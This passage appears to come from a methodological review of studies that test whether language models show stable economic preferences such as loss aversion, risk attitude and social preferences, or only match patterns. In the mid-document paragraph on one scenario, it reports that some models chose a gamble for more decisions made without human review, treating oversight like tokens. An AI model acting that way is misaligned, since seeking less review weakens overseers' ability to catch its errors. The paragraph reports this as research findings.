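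The random labels still don't show whether GPT-5.2 was using gender to guess at missing facts. Foltyn and Olsson (2026) come closer to answering that in *The Worth of a “Wo”*. When they changed only "man" to "woman" in requests to 33 models, the models recommended 1.8 percentage points less in equity funds on average. Giving the models more information about the investor reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it, so some of the gap probably came from guesses about missing facts. The rest could be a response to gender itself, or a guess about something the fuller requests still left out.

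| Possible source of the gap | What the tester does | Result if this is the only source |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women ask for different things | Swaps the gender label and keeps the request | The advice stays the same |
| Gender stands in for a missing fact | States that fact in both versions | The gap disappears |
| The model responds to gender itself | States every relevant fact and swaps the label | The gap remains |

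Human advisers also treat men and women differently, but these experiments are much harder to run on them. In *Gender differences in financial advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025) studied the minutes of about 27,000 real meetings and found that advisers recommended more expensive funds to women, even after accounting for risk. They could not rerun a meeting with only the client's gender changed, so they looked for indirect signs of stereotyping. One sign was that women with more financial aptitude turned down recommendations more often, while men with more aptitude did not.

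## Does a trait measured in one task show up in another?

Someone who hates losing money will probably hate it in more than one setting. If they refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, they may also buy more insurance than their neighbours or keep more of their savings in cash. Tests of cross-task consistency are based on this idea. If choices express one underlying trait, measurements of it from different tasks should agree.

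If a model is pattern matching, there is less reason to expect its choices in one task to agree with its choices in another. The familiar answers to questions about gambles and about selling shares come from different kinds of text, so the model could follow a different stereotype in each. Before comparing tasks, a researcher has to check that the model's choices are consistent within one task. If its loss aversion depends on which option comes first, there is no single value to compare across tasks.

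### Consistency within one task

Economists check this with rules that stable preferences should satisfy. Four invented assets can illustrate three of these rules. The standard deviation of an asset's return measures its risk.

| Asset | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 10% |
| Q | 10% | 30% |
| R | 14% | 45% |
| S | 5% | 35% |

Transitivity means that an investor who chooses P over Q, and Q over R, also chooses P over R. An investor who chose R over P instead could lose money by trading in a circle. Starting with R, the investor could pay a dealer a small fee to swap it for Q, another to swap Q for P, and a third to swap P for R, and would then hold the original asset again, having paid three fees.

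Dominance means choosing an asset that is better in every respect. P has a higher return and lower risk than S, so anyone who doesn't enjoy risk should choose P.

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, if an investor picks P three times as often as Q, adding a third option S that is worse than both shouldn't change that ratio.

The three rules test whether choices are consistent with each other, not whether they are sensible. Someone who always picked the highest return would satisfy all three without considering risk.

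Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models with menus like these. They used 170 assets and required a one-letter answer, so the results describe what a model chooses before it has done any written reasoning. For the seven models with published weights, they also read the internal scores behind each choice. A model computes a score for every word or letter it could produce next, and at the setting they used, the gap between two scores determines the odds:

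odds of A over B = e^(score of A − score of B).

Equal scores give even odds, and a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. A researcher can therefore tell from a single question how strongly a model prefers an asset, which isn't possible with a person's single choice. For the five private models, Buchanan and Foster mostly had to estimate the odds by asking the same question many times.

They calculated six measures, each with a maximum of 1.

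| Measure | What a perfect score requires | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Preferring the dominant asset | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as an asset gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | No circular choices | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Completeness | Always answering with one of the letters offered | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Independence | Unchanged odds when a dominated asset joins the menu | 0.122 | 0.920 |
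| Reflexivity | Even odds between two identical assets | 0.000 | 0.836 |

Eleven models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lower. Buchanan and Foster showed each menu in both orders and averaged the results, which separates a preference for an asset from a preference for its position. The scores therefore somewhat overstate the consistency a user would see, because a user normally asks once, in one order.

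The reflexivity scores show that several models picked almost entirely by position when both options were the same asset. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs the user nothing, because the assets are identical. It could cost something if the assets were merely similar. Gemma 4's score, which rounds to zero, implies an average gap of at least 8.3 between the internal scores of two identical options, while an extra percentage point of expected return moved the gap by at most about 1.5. If position had the same effect on different assets, it could outweigh more than five percentage points of return. Buchanan and Foster describe the bias in one place as limited to identical assets and in another as affecting nearly identical ones, so it isn't clear how far it extends.

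Gemma 4 also had the lowest score on independence, 0.122. That score corresponds to a worse third asset changing the odds between two others by a factor of about 15. For example, odds of 4 to 1 might become 60 to 1. The same asset stays ahead, so a model can rank assets consistently and still fail this test. The failure changes the model's choice only when two assets are nearly tied.

High scores on these last two measures aren't always a good sign. A model that chose at random would get a perfect score on both, because its odds would always be even. Llama 3.1 8B, which did best on both, was also the least decisive model, with ten extra percentage points of return changing its odds by a factor of less than 1.5. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of this model to choose more and more decisively, independence fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then 0.496.

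They also summarised each model's attitude to risk in one number, β, by assuming that it values an asset at

expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²).

A positive β means the model is risk-averse. Assets P and Q above have values of 6 − 136β and 10 − 1,000β, which are equal when β is about 0.0046. GPT-4o has a β of 0.007, so it should choose the safer P, while GPT-4o mini has a β of 0.004 and should choose Q. All twelve models had a positive β, and the highest was nearly four times the lowest.

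To check the method, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to behave as if β were 0.0045, about half its original value, and then estimated β at 0.00456 from menus the model had not seen. So the method can find a trait that is known to be there. But the training and the check used the same kind of menu, and the researchers did not test whether the model had also become less cautious about insurance or a job offer.

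### From gambles to selling shares

Yee and Koh compared two tasks. One of their four conditions for a valid measurement, which they call coherence, is that values from different experiments should be related as theory predicts. For example, λ measured with gambles should correlate positively with loss aversion inferred from sales of shares. Across their simulated investors, the correlation between λ and the disposition effect was +0.42. They take this as evidence that one trait governs both choices and that the models were not just matching superficial patterns.

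The condition is easy to meet because it requires only a correlation above zero, and with 2,400 simulated investors even a correlation of 0.04 would be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.42 means differences in λ account for about 18% of the variation in the disposition effect. Pooling investors with different profiles can also create a correlation, a problem that belongs in the discussion of how different traits relate to each other.

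Results from two tasks can also be perfectly correlated even if the λ values differ for every investor. For example, one task might give three investors values of 1, 2 and 3, while the other gives them 2, 4 and 6. Yee and Koh never converted the disposition effect into a value of λ, so they could not check whether the values matched.

Their measure of the disposition effect is also doubtful. The paper's appendix defines it as the share of gains investors sell divided by the share of losses they sell, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. The human benchmark is 1.6. The models' values ran from 0.06 under the rational profile to 0.21 under the most biased one. On that definition, the simulated investors sold losers far more readily than winners, which is the opposite of the disposition effect. The positive correlation would then mean only that the more loss-averse investors showed this reversed bias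 less strongly. Yee and Koh rate the measure as weak, and it gave inconsistent results when they split the data in half.

### Does loss aversion predict the disposition effect?

The theory behind the +0.42 is less secure than the coherence condition requires. In *What Drives the Disposition Effect?* (2009), the economists Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong showed that prospect theory, the standard account of loss aversion, does not always predict a disposition effect.

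A small calculation shows why the two can come apart. An investor bought two shares at $100 each. The winner is now at $115 and the loser at $85, and each is equally likely to rise or fall by $10. Suppose first that the investor multiplies losses by λ but otherwise counts every dollar equally. The value of each choice is then

keep the winner: ½ × 25 + ½ × 5 = 15

sell the winner: 15

keep the loser: −λ × (½ × 5 + ½ × 25) = −15λ

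sell the loser: −15λ.

The investor is indifferent between keeping and selling either share, however large λ is. If the shares can move by $20 instead, the winner could become a loss and the loser could become a gain. Keeping either share is then worse than selling it by exactly 2.5 × (λ − 1), so greater loss aversion increases the investor's preference for selling by the same amount for both shares.

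The disposition effect comes from another part of prospect theory, in which each additional dollar counts for a little less. With the power of 0.88 mentioned earlier and moves of $10, selling the winner is worth 15^0.88, or about 10.84, while keeping it is worth about 10.56 on average, so the investor sells it. For the loser, the same two numbers are multiplied by −λ, so keeping it is less painful. This happens even when λ is 1, meaning the investor isn't loss-averse.

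A higher λ increases the advantage of keeping the loser, so an investor who sometimes chooses at random might show the effect more often. Prospect theory therefore allows a positive correlation but doesn't require one. A correlation of zero would not have proved that the models lacked a stable trait, and +0.42 is weaker evidence of a stable trait than it seems.

Pattern matching could also explain the result. Writers on finance have long attributed the disposition effect to the pain of realising losses. A model that had learned this association could apply it whenever a profile mentioned painful losses, and so produce a link that the theory doesn't strictly imply.

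### Choice tasks and games

A study with two tasks can make only one comparison between tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave three models with published weights fifteen choice tasks, ten established and five new, and compared the results with how the same models played three games. In the choice tasks, the models decided how to divide money between themselves and someone else, or whether to give up money for the environment.

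In one of the games, two players each receive ten tokens a round and decide how many to contribute to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor, a net loss of 0.6, and gives 0.8 to the partner. A player should then contribute if they value both payoffs equally, but not if they care only about their own.

In the choice tasks, all three models gave their own payoff and the other person's roughly equal weight. In the games, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight, and the environment less than they had in the choice tasks. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the gap persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

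Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 profiles with different priorities. The models' choices broadly followed these profiles, but more closely in some tasks than in others. When the profile made the environment the only priority, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.95 in the choice tasks. It was 0.99 and 0.88 in two of the games, but only 0.42 in the third, where players draw on a shared resource that can run out.

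Results from the games matched each other more closely than they matched results from the choice tasks, especially on the weight given to money and the environment. When Abels and colleagues fitted a description of a model's behaviour to one game and used it to predict the model's choices in another, the predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the model would follow its profile perfectly. This is a more demanding test than a correlation because the description has to predict particular choices.

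However, the games also had more in common than the choice tasks did. All three used tokens, environmental scores and a partner who followed a fixed rule disclosed in the prompt. A model might have less reason to be generous to such a partner than to an anonymous recipient in a choice task. Each game also had only one wording. Something carried over between the games, but it could be a way of playing with scripted partners rather than a general attitude to other people.

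### What models say and what they do

Economists distinguish what people say they want (stated preferences) from what their choices imply they want (revealed preferences). The difference matters for testing models because a questionnaire takes much less work than a set of experiments.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested when a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour. They gave eleven models two kinds of questionnaire. One measured broad personality traits, such as agreeableness, and the other measured specific intentions, such as the intention to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. The models then did four tasks covering risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with what others say).

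When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the tasks other than implicit bias. It was 0.67 for honesty but only 0.22 for risk-taking. The correlation also varied widely between models. Across all four tasks, it averaged +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had stated. The broad personality traits hardly predicted behaviour.

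When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, though, the model can see its earlier answers and may be staying consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also ran the two in separate conversations. The link broke down for sycophancy but held for implicit bias, where the models' behaviour was nearly the same in every conversation. Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not bring their behaviour into line.

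Yee and Koh's simulated investors had no memory of the gambles when they came to sell shares, but the same profile was in the prompt both times. Their answers may therefore agree because both draw on the same visible text, as two answers in one conversation can. Following a profile consistently is useful, but in that case the agreement shows only that the model can apply a description in two settings, not that it has a trait of its own.

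### How consistent are people?

People's consistency across measures is a lower standard for models than one might expect. Yee and Koh cite research in which people's self-described risk aversion had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their choices when money was at stake. Kocielnik and colleagues give about 0.20 as the usual upper limit for broad personality traits as predictors of specific behaviour, and 0.47 for stated intentions.

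Part of the reason is that each measurement is noisy. If a measure's reliability is its correlation with itself when the same people take it twice, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Yee and Koh put the reliability of survey measures of overconfidence at about 0.5. If two measures each had that reliability, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. People may therefore be more consistent than their scores suggest.

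Noise is easier to rule out in models than in people. Researchers can ask a model the same question fifty times and average out the random variation, whereas a person would get bored or remember their earlier answers. If a model's results in two tasks still disagree after averaging, noise in its answers can't be the reason.

Another explanation is that the trait is narrower than its name suggests, which can be true of people and models alike. Someone may gamble with money but be careful about their health. A weak relationship between results on two tasks therefore doesn't show that a person or a model is matching patterns, but it does show that one task is a poor guide to the other. People's answers to a questionnaire are poor guides too, but a company that wants to know how a model will invest its customers' savings still shouldn't rely on the model's answers.

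The human correlation of 0.3 comes from people who differ naturally, while Yee and Koh's 0.42 comes from simulated investors whose profiles were written to make them differ. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that the models were more consistent than people.

### When agreement is very high

A model could do much better than people by applying one simple rule everywhere. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found signs of this in newer models. In their basic task, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that maximizes its average winnings should switch to the guaranteed amount at around 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral because the offers were in whole tokens.

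Newer OpenAI models were also generally less affected by the order of the options and the format of the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes occur because the newer models more often calculate each option's average payoff and choose the larger one, a method that gives the same answer however someone words the question.

They then compared behaviour across 21 conditions, including gambles for tokens and realistic decisions about medicine, farming and investment. The context shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. It shifted the choices of their successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in only one, about a teachers' pension fund. The older models could usually calculate the averages too, but they more often based their choices on the story instead. Of the replies that chose the higher average, 35% of GPT-4o's and 93% of GPT-5.6's never discussed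 the situation.

Whether more consistent behaviour is an improvement depends on the situation. In one scenario, an AI system chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review. One option guarantees 14 in every 100. The other gives an even chance of 80 or 10, an average of 45. Claude Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, arguing that human review catches its errors and that more independence isn't a goal in itself. When the guaranteed number was 34, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only compared it with 45 and took the gamble. They treated unreviewed decisions like tokens, which makes their behaviour more consistent but ignores a difference between the two that arguably matters.

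Claude Opus 5 was the least consistent of the leading models in the study, and some of its variation is harder to defend. In the basic token task, its switching point moved by almost one token depending on which option came first. A single consistency score would combine this fault with its response to the question about human review.

GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly stable in the token task, but its simple rule did not hold when the stakes changed. It was neutral about risk when gambles were worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a guaranteed amount about 8% below the average to avoid the risk.

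High agreement would be more informative if the trait predicted answers that neither a simple rule nor a stereotype would give. Suppose a model acting as a loss-averse investor shows a λ of 2.25 in gambles with a possible loss of $100. It then advises the same investor on a business contract with an even chance of a profit or a $20,000 loss. If λ carries over, the model should reject the contract when the possible profit is $40,000 and accept it at $50,000, because the threshold is 2.25 × $20,000, or $45,000. A model that considers only the average outcome would accept both contracts, and one that follows the stereotype of a loss-hating person would reject both.

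## Do traits relate to each other as theory predicts?

A model could show the same loss aversion in every task because it has one general picture of an irrational investor, who hates losses, follows the crowd, chases trends and overrates their own judgement. Its loss aversion would then be consistent across tasks, but every other bias would rise and fall with it.

Yee and Koh use their third test, cross-parameter structure, to argue that their profiles did more than call up such a stereotype.

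### An idea from the 1950s

Psychologists developed this kind of check because they can't observe most of what they measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a concept such as anxiety gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of relations to other concepts and to behaviour. A test of anxiety gains support when its scores relate to other things as the network predicts. If a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be badly designed.

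*From Prompts to Constructs* describes a case where it is hard to say which of these went wrong. In simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an authority tells the participant to give another person electric shocks, models told to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no personality prompt. One would expect this result if agreeable people are kind, but the opposite if they are compliant.

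Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned the idea into a practical check in 1959 by proposing that researchers measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), while measurements of different traits should agree much less (discriminant validity). The example below uses invented numbers for two traits, loss aversion and herding, each measured by choices and by a questionnaire.

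| Measurements compared | If the traits are distinct | If there is one general stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion by choices and by questionnaire | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Herding by choices and by questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Loss aversion and herding, both by choices | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Loss aversion and herding, both by questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Loss aversion by choices and herding by questionnaire | 0.05 | 0.50 |

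The first two rows look equally good in both columns, so agreement between tasks can't rule out a general stereotype, but the other three rows can. The table also shows effects of the measurement method. When the traits are distinct, loss aversion and herding correlate at 0.25 if both are measured by questionnaire, perhaps because some respondents agree with whatever they read. Language models can do this too. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

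Yee and Koh can't fill in such a table, because they measured most traits with only one task. They do report correlations between different traits, which matter most for detecting a general stereotype.

### The six predictions

The correlations cover 2,400 simulated investors, with all profiles and models combined. The +0.42 in the first row is the correlation between gambles and share sales discussed earlier.

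| Pair | Prediction | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| λ and disposition effect | Positive | +0.42 |
| λ and probability weighting | Positive | +0.38 |
| Overconfidence and herding | Negative | −0.31 |
| λ and herding | Zero or negative | −0.08 |
| Extrapolation and herding | Zero | +0.05 |
| Anchoring and the other biases | Zero | Between −0.12 and +0.12 |

All six correlations match the predictions, but a general stereotype would also produce the two positive ones, so only the other four are evidence against that explanation. The prediction for λ and probability weighting also has weak theoretical support, because prospect theory includes both but doesn't imply that people with more of one have more of the other.

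The negative correlation is the most informative result, because a general stereotype would have made it positive. However, its sign is in doubt because Yee and Koh don't say whether they reversed their overconfidence scale before calculating it. They measure overconfidence by coverage, the share of an investor's forecast ranges that contain the true figure, so lower coverage means more overconfidence. If they didn't reverse the scale, −0.31 would mean that more overconfident investors followed the crowd more.

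Correlations near zero are easier to obtain, because a measure that recorded only noise would correlate with nothing, so they are informative only if both measures work. The herding measure passes that check, since the herding-prone profile raised the rate of following the crowd from 61% to 90%. The anchoring measure is less convincing because it moved only from 0.61 to 0.67.

The reported p-values are also hard to reconcile with the sample size. With 2,400 independent investors, a correlation as strong as −0.08 would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 times, but Yee and Koh report a p-value of 0.18. That p-value and the 0.42 they report for extrapolation and herding would fit a sample of roughly 270. They may have adjusted for the similarity between investors with the same profile, as they did when comparing profiles. If so, the results rest on much less independent evidence than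 2,400 independent investors would provide.

### How pooling creates correlations

Combining profiles can create a correlation between two traits that are unrelated within every profile. For example, shoe size and vocabulary may be unrelated among children of the same age, but in a group of six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds, those with bigger feet tend to know more words.

The size of the effect depends on how far apart the groups are. Cohen's d measures this as the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation within a group. Comparing the rational profile with a biased one, Yee and Koh report d = 1.82 for λ and d = 0.88 for the disposition effect. Suppose that half of the investors have one profile and half have the other, and that the two traits are unrelated within each profile. The correlation between an investor's profile and a trait is then

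r = d ÷ √(d² + 4).

This gives 1.82 ÷ 2.70 = 0.67 for λ and 0.88 ÷ 2.19 = 0.40 for the disposition effect. Since the profile is the only link between the traits, their correlation is the product:

0.67 × 0.40 = 0.27.

Two unrelated traits can show a correlation of 0.27 because the researcher wrote two profiles that shift both. This is an illustration, not a reanalysis, because the real data combine six profiles and four models. In this simple case, the traits would need a correlation of about 0.22 within each profile for the overall correlation to reach 0.42.

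Pooling can produce the other results too. Suppose the loss-averse profile raises only λ and the herding-prone profile raises only herding, by the amounts Yee and Koh report, while the other four profiles change neither. The investors with a high λ are then never the ones who follow the crowd, and the correlation across all six profiles is −0.07, close to the observed −0.08. For overconfidence and herding, the same calculation gives −0.31 if each of the two matching profiles also lowers the other trait by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Such a drop is plausible because the overconfident profile describes an investor who spots trends that others miss, while the herding-prone profile describes someone who values collective wisdom.

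Differences between models also push up the pooled correlation, even if the traits are unrelated within each model. Under the rational profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value of the four models on five of the eight measures, including λ, herding and probability weighting. Under the same profile, λ and probability weighting have a correlation of 0.87 across the four models, but four points are too few to trust.

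The pooled correlations are not all positive, as they would be if every biased profile had raised every bias. This is some evidence against the crude stereotype of an investor who has every bias at once. But the correlations mainly describe how the profiles differ, and a table of each profile's effect on each trait would show that more directly. Yee and Koh don't publish such a table or report correlations within profiles.

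### What does a simulated investor carry from one task to the next?

A person brings the same memories, habits and temperament to every task. In Yee and Koh's study, only the model and the profile stay the same when an investor goes from evaluating a gamble to selling a share. As far as the paper describes, 100 investors with the same profile and model differ only through randomness in the answers and in the scenarios, so one investor's response to the gamble is no more connected to that investor's share sale than to any of the other 99 investors' sales.

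If that is right, the correlation within a profile should be about zero, and the whole +0.42 comes from differences between profiles and models. Shuffling the investors within each combination of profile and model, so that one investor's gambles are paired with another's sales, would be a simple test. If the correlation stays the same, the individual investors contributed nothing to it. The study would then have 24 distinct cases (six profiles in each of four models) rather than 2,400.

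Simulated agents can have more than this if the researcher gives them a history. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Llama 3.3 70B search for rewards at nine locations. Locations further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each agent played alone and then with a partner, and the pair ended up midway between their two choices. Every prompt included a record of the agent's earlier rounds, so two agents with the same profile could develop differently depending on their luck.

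Among people who had played the same game, those who gave more weight to their partner's preference were less inclined to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures. The correlation was −0.25 in people and −0.15 in agents with profiles. After Okada and colleagues allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were, it shrank to −0.13 in people and to −0.04 in agents, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The distance between two agents' choices depended heavily on which profiles the researchers had paired, so much of the agents' correlation may have come from the pairing. In a smaller group of 100 agents without profiles, the weight an agent gave its partner's preference had no detectable relation to how it divided credit and blame.

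### Answers that follow the profile too closely

Correlations can also have the right signs but be too strong. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) compared 14,000 participants in a European survey with simulated versions of the same people. Each profile had 31 facts about a person, including country, age, income and how much they valued things like tradition or helping others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini used these profiles to answer 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. Each question went in a separate call, so the prompt didn't include the model's earlier answers.

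Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variation in answers the profile could predict. On a scale where 1 is the total variation among real people's answers, the predictable variation was 0.192 for people, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. Simulated people with the same profile mostly agree, while real people with the same profile often disagree because a profile leaves out most of a person's life.

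The models relied especially on facts about a person that sounded like the question. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, the value a person placed on nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% in people's answers, where country mattered more. This is close to pattern matching by topic, because the models gave a relevant fact far more influence than it has among real people.

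If a few facts drive many answers, the answers will also move together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the answers contain. A standard calculation turns the correlations among the 15 questions into 15 numbers called eigenvalues, e₁ to e₁₅, each of which gives the variation along one independent direction. The ratio is

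(e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₅)² ÷ (e₁² + e₂² + … + e₁₅²).

For two questions with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, and the ratio simplifies to 2 ÷ (1 + r²). The ratio is 2 if the questions are unrelated and 1 if their answers always move together. With 15 questions, the maximum is 15.

The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These figures imply that answers to two questions typically correlate, ignoring sign, at about 0.20 in people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the models. If a single stereotype governed every answer, the ratio would be near 1, so the models are doing more than applying one stereotype, but the people they simulate are much simpler than real people.

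Noise in people's answers explains part of the gap. Suchecki and Florès calculated that noise alone could account for the difference in predictability only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer. They treat the participation ratio separately, but noise raises it too, because it weakens correlations and makes answers look more independent. If the survey questions have a reliability of 0.7, removing the noise would lower the human ratio to about 7.1. The same correction for GPT-5-mini, whose measured reliability was 0.825, would lower its ratio to about 4.1. The two ratios would match only if human reliability were about 0.45, which is low but not absurd for a single survey question. The finding that profiles determine too much is therefore better supported than the finding that the models have half as many dimensions as people.

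Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found the same excess of order in questionnaires about work. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, they gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and compared the models' answers to 68 questions with those of 263 real employees. They used a modern version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison, which divides the average correlation between questions from two different scales by the average correlation between questions from the same scale. If questions about engagement correlate at 0.45 with questions about performance, and questions within each scale correlate at 0.50, the ratio is 0.9. A ratio above 0.85 suggests that the two scales do not measure distinct things.

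On average, 67% of the models' pairs of scales exceeded this limit, compared with 33% of the pairs in the human data. A single overall tendency to answer favourably or unfavourably also explained more of the models' answers than of people's. This excess regularity can produce false findings. The researchers checked seven chains in which one attitude might affect another through a third. None showed a clear effect in the human data, but four showed a significant effect in the simulated data.

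In that study, a model answered all the questions in one reply, so it could make later answers consistent with earlier ones. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Probable but Not Valid*, included 14 models that return separate probabilities for each question. When answers are independent, correlations across a simulated sample can come only from the profiles. The researchers compared the whole pattern of correlations with the human one, scoring a perfect match as 1. The 100 real employees scored 0.92 against the full human sample. The median of 47 ordinary language models was 0.73, and the separate-answer models scored between 0.15 and 0.66.

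They also used a statistical formula fitted to other employees to predict each answer from the profile, and it scored only 0.23. The profile facts alone can therefore reproduce only a little of the structure found in real people. Twelve of the 14 separate-answer models beat the formula, so they must have drawn on other knowledge of which answers go together. The question of whether textbook knowledge could also produce Yee and Koh's pattern applies to pattern matchers in general.

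A test that checks only the sign of a correlation can miss a large error in its size. Yee and Koh predict whether each correlation should be positive, negative or zero, but they give no human data on how strong it should be. If overconfidence and herding had a correlation of −0.1 in real investors, a simulated correlation of −0.31 would have the right sign but be about three times too strong.

### Changing one trait and watching the others

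An experiment can avoid the pooling problem by changing one trait and checking whether unrelated ones stay the same. When Yee and Koh replaced the rational profile with the loss-averse one, λ rose from 1.12 to as much as 3.00. If the profile affects only loss aversion, the rate of following the crowd should stay near 61%, but they don't report that rate for the loss-averse profile. They do report that anchoring rose from 0.61 to 0.67. The paper's introduction attributes this rise to the loss-averse profile, although none of the six profiles describes anchoring.

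Okada and colleagues compared three ways of giving agents an attitude to risk. One described an attitude and an intention, such as leaning towards the bolder option when a choice involves risk. Another used a label, such as "a moderately risk-tolerant person", and the third used broad personality traits. The team wrote five versions of each, from cautious to bold, and fitted a formula to the agents' choices to estimate their attitude to risk, how quickly they learned from attacks, and how far they applied a lesson from one location to others. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the five versions.

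| Type of profile | Attitude to risk | Learning rate | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude and intention | 0.00–1.34 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.00–0.70 |
| Label | 0.00–1.35 | 0.20–0.95 | 0.00–0.70 |
| Personality traits | 0.07–0.92 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.00–0.74 |

Okada and colleagues wanted to change only the first column. They chose the attitude-and-intention profiles partly because the personality profiles also changed how agents learned. But the other two types did too, and the learning rate varied least under the personality profiles.

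Some of this movement may come from the task. The most cautious agents never left the safest location, so their choices can't show how they would learn from an attack. The boldest agents may also have varied their choices too little to measure how they learn. The researchers could distinguish a real change in learning from a failure to measure it by showing every agent the same series of attacks and asking it to estimate the danger.

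A profile may also fail to produce the trait it describes. Okada and colleagues call one profile risk-averse, but its instructions are to prefer the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly, which describes risk neutrality. Agents with this profile scored 0.33 on a scale where 1 is neutral and lower values are more cautious, so their behavior matched the profile's name but not its instructions.

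### The neutrality gap

Traits can be linked in real people, so when one changes, a model may reasonably infer that another has also changed. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a similar case, in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and inferred that competitors' prices had changed too. The remedy is to state the linked detail in the prompt, for example by specifying both a client's gender and income.

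Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested pairs of traits that should have little to do with each other. For one pair, they changed a person's attitude to risk and asked the model whether the person would use a vivid orange phone case or a dull grey one. The prompt either omitted any mention of colour, specified a preference for bright or muted colours, or specified that the person had no consistent preference. They also asked a separate question about risk to check that the model was still following the changed part of the profile.

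With two options, Ren and colleagues' measure is the change in the probability of choosing one of them. If the risk-seeking person picks the orange case 80% of the time and the cautious person 60%, the change is 0.20. The researchers counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. If people have no colour preference, their attitude to risk shouldn't affect how often they choose each case, though they don't have to choose each one half the time.

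When the prompt said the person preferred one kind of colour, a change in the other trait shifted the choice in at most 3.6% of 477 test cases. When it said the person had no preference, the same kind of change shifted the choice in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The models still responded to the risk attitude where they should, so they hadn't ignored the profile.

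A link between bold people and bold colours can't fully explain why models shifted, because some also shifted when the trait that changed was patience and the choice was between a horizontal and a vertical layout. With equally vivid reds and blues, two of the five models hardly shifted, while two others shifted on more than four fifths of the items.

A model can register a fact without acting on it, and this can distort an economic experiment. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between a volatile and a stable fund, and measured how much more often risk-seeking people chose the volatile one. The prompt stated that the person had no colour preference and that the brochures' colours were random. The difference averaged 95 percentage points when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, but 69.5 when it had the dull one. This drop came from three of the five models, and telling them to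 ignore the colours didn't remove it. Two of the three had registered that the person had no colour preference, since they reported it correctly at least 97% of the time.

Stating a definite preference prevents the unwanted shift but can cause another. When the prompt said the person liked muted colours, some models also made that person more cautious. In one model, the effect of the risk attitude fell to 82% of its original size, so the link worked in both directions.

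All five models were mid-sized with published weights, and larger models may do better. Ren and colleagues also tested eight commercial models in ten-turn conversations, with an instruction that limited where the risk attitude should apply and supplied a default preference. The instruction reduced the unwanted shifts in all eight models, but only three kept them negligible throughout while still responding properly to the risk attitude.

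Some changes to a profile affect the models' answers by roughly the right amount. In their first study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one fact at a time about each employee. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other staff. Changing the person's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the human data showed no clear gender difference. But changing the person's role moved the answers on almost every scale in the direction of the human difference, including five scales on which the survey didn't establish that managers differ from other staff.

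## Could a system that only matches patterns pass all three tests?

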